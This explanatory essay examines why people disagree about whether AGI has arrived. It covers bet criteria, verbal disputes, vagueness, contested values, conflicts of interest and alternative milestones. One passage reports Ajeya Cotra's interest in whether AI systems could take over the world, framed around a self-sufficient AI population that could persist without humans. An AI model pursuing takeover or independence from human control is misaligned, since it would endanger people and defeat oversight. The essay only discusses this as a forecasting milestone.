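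In other ways, Marcus and Brundage wrote better rules than Metaculus did. Their judges can count a task as feasible even if no company has done it, as long as it would take only about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The lack of a demonstration therefore doesn't have to decide the result, as it can on Metaculus.

They also clarified their terms early and by agreement. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, they restricted it to proofs that build on existing libraries of formal mathematics, or that need only a limited amount of further reading. The AI now has to formalise 20 papers from different areas without failing on any. A system that succeeded with 95% of such papers would have only a 36% chance of getting all 20 right (0.95²⁰), and one that succeeded with 99% would have an 82% chance.

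### What a verdict would commit anyone to

All these criteria still relied on the judgement of an expert panel, a question's author and two experts, or judges with "broad discretion". A written criterion works best for cases its writer imagined, and the writers did not foresee models that had read most of the internet. Forecasters who grade their own predictions can have the same problem. In a post from Planned Obsolescence (2026), a forecaster reviewed her own predictions from that January, including one that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. After a run of AI-generated theorems, the prediction seemed clearly wrong, but the result was more ambiguous on a closer look. Choosing judges beforehand stops either side from picking them after seeing the result, but it does not remove this kind of ambiguity.

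The losing side also has to concede only what it agreed to in advance. Forecasters who get a date wrong on Metaculus lose points but can keep using the term AGI however they like. Marcus has committed himself to more, since he and Brundage agreed that success at eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality, but he could still say that something else was missing. In September 2025, traders on Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* put a 42% chance on AGI before 2029 but only 19% on Marcus saying before 2030 that it had been achieved.

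Brundage made no matching commitment about what a failure would show. When Marcus cited the ten tasks in reply to Huang, he used them as evidence against AGI, a use the bet's terms do not cover. A system with the abilities of an ordinary educated adult would very probably fail to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, and so would a narrow system, so failing that task is little evidence of which kind a system is. Brundage could lose the bet over the screenplay alone and still reasonably believe that AGI has arrived.

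## Why does the dispute continue when both sides see the same results?

Chen and colleagues claimed that current models have human-level intelligence, and Gary Marcus's group denied it. Both sides were looking at much the same results, and neither accused the other of misreporting a score. People who disagree in this way may mean different things by "AGI", or they may share a definition but face a borderline case. They may also care about different abilities or have something to gain from one answer. Most arguments about AGI have more than one of these causes, and each cause needs a different remedy.

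### Barring the word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers describes a way to tell whether people disagree about the facts or only about what a word means. He borrows an example from William James in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. Whether the man has gone round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He has if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. People who agree on where the man and the squirrel were have nothing left to argue about once they notice the two meanings.

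Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. The same sentence can start a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a real one between another. Distinguishing two senses of "go round" would not settle a disagreement about whether the animal was a squirrel or a mouse.

His test, the method of elimination, has three steps:

1. Stop using the disputed word.
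2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still really disagree about, and that is part of what they were arguing about before.
3. If there is such a sentence, argue about that instead. If there is none, the dispute was probably only about the word.

A few very basic words may have no substitutes. If a language's only moral word were "good", banning it could leave people unable to state a genuine moral disagreement. But anyone can describe what a model does without using the word "AGI".

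Yudkowsky gave similar advice in *Taboo Your Words* (2008), named after a party game in which players have to get a partner to say "baseball" without using words such as "bat" or "hit". In his example, two people argue over whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound. If neither may say "sound", one says that the tree causes vibrations, the other says that nobody hears it, and they find that they agree. But if one person expects Socrates to die after drinking hemlock and another expects him to live, they will still disagree whatever words they use.

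The method can also expose disagreement between people who seem to agree. Yudkowsky guessed that at least half of any group of futurists would expect artificial intelligence within thirty years, but that they would describe very different things if they could not use words like "think" or "computers". Huang and Agüera y Arcas both say that AGI has arrived, but Huang was answering a question in March about an AI that could run a billion-dollar company, while Agüera y Arcas is referring to models that have language.

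Chalmers suggests replacing a disputed word with numbered versions. Chen and colleagues could then claim AGI₁, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, while Marcus's group denied AGI₂, flexible and reliable competence in situations nobody has prepared the system for. Yudkowsky would not stop there, because a new label can hide as much as the old one. He would have both sides describe what they expect the models to do. Judging by what each side has published, this is roughly what would be left:

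| Subject | What both sides can accept | What is left to argue about |
|---|---|---|
| The history of the term | Researchers have used "AGI" in several ways | What older papers meant by it, which is not a question about any model |
| Independent goals | Current models lack them | Nothing |
| Mathematical proofs | Models have solved some open problems | Whether models can find new methods or only recombine existing ones |
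| Reliability | Models make mistakes | How much worse they get when a task changes slightly |
| New tasks | Models score well on many familiar kinds of task | How well they do on unfamiliar ones without special tuning |
| Learning on the job | Models learn more slowly than people do | Whether they can keep getting better at a job over weeks |

Marcus and his co-authors predict that models will do well under test conditions but become less reliable in real settings that differ only modestly from those conditions. A hospital could check this by changing the layout of its records and seeing whether a model's diagnoses become less accurate.

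Their view of new tasks also applies to mathematics. They argued that models had solved open problems mainly by searching through and recombining existing techniques very fast, and that some of those problems had stayed open only because they were obscure. The Riemann hypothesis is not obscure, so if the proof of November 2026 holds up, the remaining question is how much of it was new.

The two groups wrote little about learning on the job, but others have debated it. Ajeya Cotra, the forecaster who edits Planned Obsolescence, wrote in early 2026 that AI agents were worse than people at it and at flexible long-term memory. She thought these weaknesses explained why agents could beat experts at one-off tasks but still do worse on long, open-ended projects.

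Commenters debated the same gap under *AGI is Here*, a LessWrong post from February 2026. One thought that closing it would require a change in how engineers build the models, which might come in six months or six years. Another thought that models that update their own notes and work in groups already had a weak form of the missing ability, and that better harnesses, the software around the models, could alone make it almost good enough. Their disagreement is real because they expect different results if companies stop improving the models and improve only the harnesses.

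Settling all these predictions would not settle the argument over the word. Chalmers counts a smaller disagreement as part of a larger one only if reasonable people who agreed on the smaller question would then agree on the larger one, with their answer depending on how they settled the smaller one. The disagreement over reliability does not meet this condition. If everyone agreed that models make strange mistakes, Chen and colleagues would not withdraw their claim, because they do not think hallucinations disqualify a model. The disagreement over performance on new tasks comes closer. Their claim would be seriously weakened if models turned out to be helpless with anything unfamiliar. But if models turned out to handle new tasks well, Marcus's group could still deny that AGI has been achieved, on the grounds that models lack persistent goals.

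The dispute between these two groups is therefore partly about what a word means. They would lose very little by dropping that argument and testing the predictions instead.

However, people cannot always set a word aside. Chalmers mentions contracts and laws, as well as words such as "torture" and "terrorism", which affect how people feel about an act even when a philosopher carefully separates their meanings. Microsoft and OpenAI could not ignore the meaning of "AGI" while a contract between them depended on it.

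### Near the border

Two people can use a word in the same way and still disagree about a borderline case. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared the approach of AGI to driving into the San Francisco Bay Area, where the ambiguity grows as you get closer. A driver leaving Los Angeles is clearly not there yet. A few hours later, the passengers may start to argue about whether they have arrived, although they have the same map and see the same road signs.

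Commenters under *AGI is Here* made similar comparisons. One wrote that "Which way is my house?" is a useful question from across the city, but not from inside the house. Another repeated an analogy he had heard from the philosopher Toby Ord, in which friends hike up a mountain into a cloud and cannot say exactly when they entered it. The exact moment may not matter, but at some point they need to rope themselves together so nobody gets lost.

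The post called Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, then about two weeks old, "minimum viable AGI", meaning just general enough to deserve the label. Its author imagined being asked in 2018 what an AGI would be able to do, and answered that it would think, plan, achieve goals, and make a meaningful attempt at most tasks that people can do. He thought the two models clearly did the first three and arguably the fourth. He admitted that they had not solved continual learning and had no robot bodies.

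One commenter replied that the term allows no exceptions, so a system is narrow if it cannot do even one task on a computer that a typical person can. This rule draws a clear line, but it puts a system that fails at one task in a thousand in the same class as a chess program. Another commenter doubted that people would stick to the rule. He thought they would be tempted to call a system an AGI even after finding a few unimportant things it could not do.

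Some people wrongly conclude from such arguments that "AGI" means nothing, but a word with a blurred border can still have clear cases on both sides of it. A pocket calculator, for example, is not an AGI on anyone's definition. The mistake can be seen with a list of 1,000 human tasks. A system that can do only one of them is not an AGI, and learning one more task never seems to turn a system that is not an AGI into one that is. Repeating that step 999 times seems to show that a system that can do all 1,000 tasks is not an AGI either. That conclusion is plainly false, and the same argument would show that nobody is tall. Philosophers have debated puzzles of this form since antiquity and still disagree about which step goes wrong.

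Whether a system counts as AGI depends on several abilities at once. Two people who agree exactly on how well Astra codes, remembers and plans may still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they weigh those abilities differently.

The remedy is to draw a line for a particular purpose and acknowledge that it is a choice. Regional planners define the Bay Area as nine counties. This settles which towns their plans cover without implying that the landscape changes at the county line. Ord's climbers need a rule for when to use the rope, and it should probably be cautious. A company deciding when to let a model work without supervision might need a different rule, and neither rule has to mark the true border of AGI.

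### Which abilities matter

Some disagreements would remain even with a clear definition and a precise threshold. Two people could know exactly what a model can do, understand each other's definitions perfectly, and still disagree about which abilities are important. One might insist that a system that cannot remember last week does not deserve to be called generally intelligent, while the other thinks that a system that can do most of an accountant's work obviously does.

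In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that some concepts, such as art and democracy, inevitably lead to arguments of this kind. He called them essentially contested concepts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* explains that, in his view, people use the words for these concepts both to describe things and to judge them, so competent speakers go on disagreeing about how to apply them without being confused. For example, calling a country democratic usually expresses approval, so people who care most about free elections and people who care most about equality each want the word to apply to what they value.

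"Intelligence" has several of the features Gallie described. The word is a compliment, the concept has many parts, new cases can change how people use it, and rivals know that others use it differently. Gallie also required the rivals to share an exemplar, an original case they all accept. In the paper, J. E. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI has one. The human mind is the obvious candidate, since nearly everyone in the dispute accepts that people are generally intelligent. They disagree about which human abilities a machine must share.

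The Nature essay makes a judgement of this sort when it concludes, in the passage Daily Nous quotes, that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are generally intelligent. No benchmark can show which standards are reasonable. If Gallie's account fits AGI, better test results will not end the dispute, though they can still change individual minds. For example, someone who cares most about learning ought to change their verdict when a model learns well.

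Aguilera Briones proposes a procedure for this situation, the Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI (DAF-AGI). It assesses how well definitions of AGI, rather than systems, could settle a public claim that AGI has arrived. Each definition gets a mark of low, partial or high on five criteria: whether competent people could agree on the result of a test, whether the definition requires breadth, whether it specifies if the system must act on its own, whether it names the people or standard the system has to match, and whether its meaning stays the same over time. The framework doesn't combine the marks into a total because that would hide the disagreements.

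Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones then applied the definitions to the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| Kind of definition | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear on comparison | Stable | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | True, if one accepts the chosen tasks |
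| Economic substitution | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided without evidence that systems can replace workers |
| DeepMind's Levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | Not established; systems were only "Emerging" |
| Ten human abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | Not established |
| Efficiency of learning | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | Not established |
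| Refusal to set a threshold | Low | – | – | – | – | None |

The only definition that supported the claim also got the lowest marks among those that set a threshold. This result is weaker evidence against people who say AGI has arrived than it seems. One person did all the scoring, and nobody has tested whether others would give the same marks. The performance definition is a composite of popular statements, not a definition somebody proposed, so a careful defender of performance could write a better one. The claim is also a composite, and definitions that demand more than "many" tasks were bound to reject it.

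Aguilera Briones admits most of these limits and tried one check, sorting the definitions by whether they reward output or the capacity behind it. The verdicts still diverged, but the same person had designed both groupings, and the paper does not present this as independent confirmation. The evidence is also out of date. The verdict on learning efficiency relied on a contest in which the best entry solved 24% of a private set of puzzles, well before Astra played ARC-AGI-3.

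A defender of the claim could say that the stricter definitions set the bar absurdly high, because a system that does most of what an educated adult is paid to do shouldn't also need the adult's memory. Aguilera Briones replies that this is a legitimate argument for choosing one definition over another, and that people should make it openly. That seems right, and the same openness is the remedy for disagreements about values. An employer and a safety regulator can each say which abilities matter for their decisions, and both can be right even if their answers differ.

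Somebody still has to choose a definition when a decision affects the public. Aguilera Briones worries about countries that regulate or buy AI using definitions written by foreign companies. The nineteen countries in one Latin American index receive about 1.12% of the world's investment in AI, although they produce about 6.6% of the world's output. Aguilera Briones suggests that they keep enough expertise to dispute a borrowed definition of AGI, check whether a system meets it, and refuse later changes to it, rather than each write their own.

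### Who gains from a yes or a no

Some people who answer the question have a stake in the answer. Nvidia sells more chips if its customers believe Huang. A company raising money may gain from saying that AGI has arrived, and one that wants to avoid regulation may gain from saying that it has not. Aguilera Briones points out that the same company can take both positions with different audiences. The most profitable answer may be "not yet, but soon", because investors can still invest in AGI before it arrives.

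In his Tech Policy Press reply to the Nature essay, Eryk Salvaggio writes that belief in humanlike thinking machines shapes psychological, social and political investments as well as financial ones. Someone who has reorganised their career around the arrival of AGI, for example, has a motive to believe it is coming.

People who want the public to take AI's dangers seriously disagree about whether it helps to say that AGI has arrived. *AGI is Here* announced its arrival in the hope that people would start taking the dangers seriously. Todd fears that people who hear this will see ordinary life going on and conclude that AGI was never a big deal.

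Sceptics also have a stake in the answer. Marcus has written six books about AI and cognitive science, has criticised claims for LLMs for years and has a public bet on what AI will fail to do. He would be embarrassed if AGI had arrived in 2026, and his readers would be disappointed. One of them replied to his article, wondering how many more like it he would have to write before the investment bubble burst. Academics who have spent decades on a rival approach may also find it hard to admit that LLMs have succeeded.

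Having a stake in the answer doesn't show that anyone is wrong. Marcus's reputation doesn't affect whether a model's diagnoses get worse when a hospital changes its records, and Huang's sales don't affect whether Astra can learn a new game. Dismissing everyone with a stake would also exclude nearly everyone who knows enough to have a useful opinion.

When we have to take someone's word for a result, it matters what they stand to gain. A company's own test results deserve more caution than results that outsiders have reproduced. Less caution is needed when someone reports evidence against their own interest, as when Hutter helped to prove that his own measure of intelligence was subjective.

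The practical remedy is to stop anyone who gains from a verdict from delivering it. DAF-AGI includes an audit for this, separate from the marks. The audit records who wrote the definition, who benefits from a verdict, who declares that a system has met the definition, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change the wording. Aguilera Briones applies the audit to the paper itself and discloses a potential professional benefit if governments adopt the wider research programme behind it.

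### Replacing the label

Several people have proposed doing without the term "AGI" because it causes so much trouble. Cotra tries to avoid it altogether. She disagrees with people who say that AGI has arrived but does not find the argument very interesting. In Planned Obsolescence, she proposes watching instead for a completely self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems that could go on copying themselves indefinitely even if every human died. They would need robots to repair power stations, mine quartz for silicon wafers, make chips and put up buildings to house them.

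Cotra chose this event because she studies whether AI systems could take over the world. Systems that killed everyone before they could maintain their own power supply would also destroy themselves. In early 2026 she thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not would within ten.

Cotra expects many people who say we already have AGI to find this forecast crazy. If she is right about them, the label is misleading about who disagrees with whom. Someone who says "AGI is here" may expect the next decade to be fairly ordinary, while Cotra, who says it is not, expects something far stranger.

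Cotra's milestone also lacks a sharp boundary. She foresees a period when people still do a few jobs in the chip industry and nobody knows whether the machines could keep running without them. The milestone also depends on how widely companies use AI, not only on what it can do. People might keep running power stations for years after AI became capable of running them. Cotra accepts this dependence because she expects the AI industry to automate itself quickly once it can, and she considers that forecast worth arguing about.

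Other proposals divide progress toward AGI into stages. Todd describes the list used by AI Futures, the group that wrote the scenario AI 2027. The first stage is an AI that could replace all the software engineers on a leading AI project, and the next is one that could fully automate AI research. A later stage is an AI at least as good as top experts at "virtually all cognitive tasks". People interpret that phrase in very different ways, so this stage has the same difficulty as earlier definitions.

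Todd's own list includes automating scientific research, doing most remote work as cheaply as a skilled person, and making the chips and solar panels that AI needs. For AI research, he suggests the fairly concrete criterion that AI has taken over the field if progress would slow more if a company stopped using its AI than if it fired all its human researchers. He estimated about a 25% chance that AI able to automate this research would exist before 2029.

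Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the effects of AI, prefers the term "transformative AI" for AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. The term covers a system that is brilliant at science but useless at most other jobs. Such a system may matter more than a mediocre one that can do everything. But Todd points out that the term does not help anyone tell in advance which systems will be transformative. Salvaggio would prefer plain descriptions of what machines do.

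Todd doubts that any of the replacement terms will catch on. Almost all internet searches on the subject are for "AI" or "AGI", and more exact terms are much less catchy. If careful people stop using "AGI", less careful people will decide what it means. But Todd reports that only about 10% of the public know what "AGI" stands for, so most people would have little to unlearn.

A better reason to keep the term is that different systems could reach the milestones separately. One could automate coding, another could do accounts and a third could run a chip factory. The list of milestones would then be complete, although no single system could do more than one of these jobs. People who want to know whether one system can learn all the jobs still need a word for such a system.
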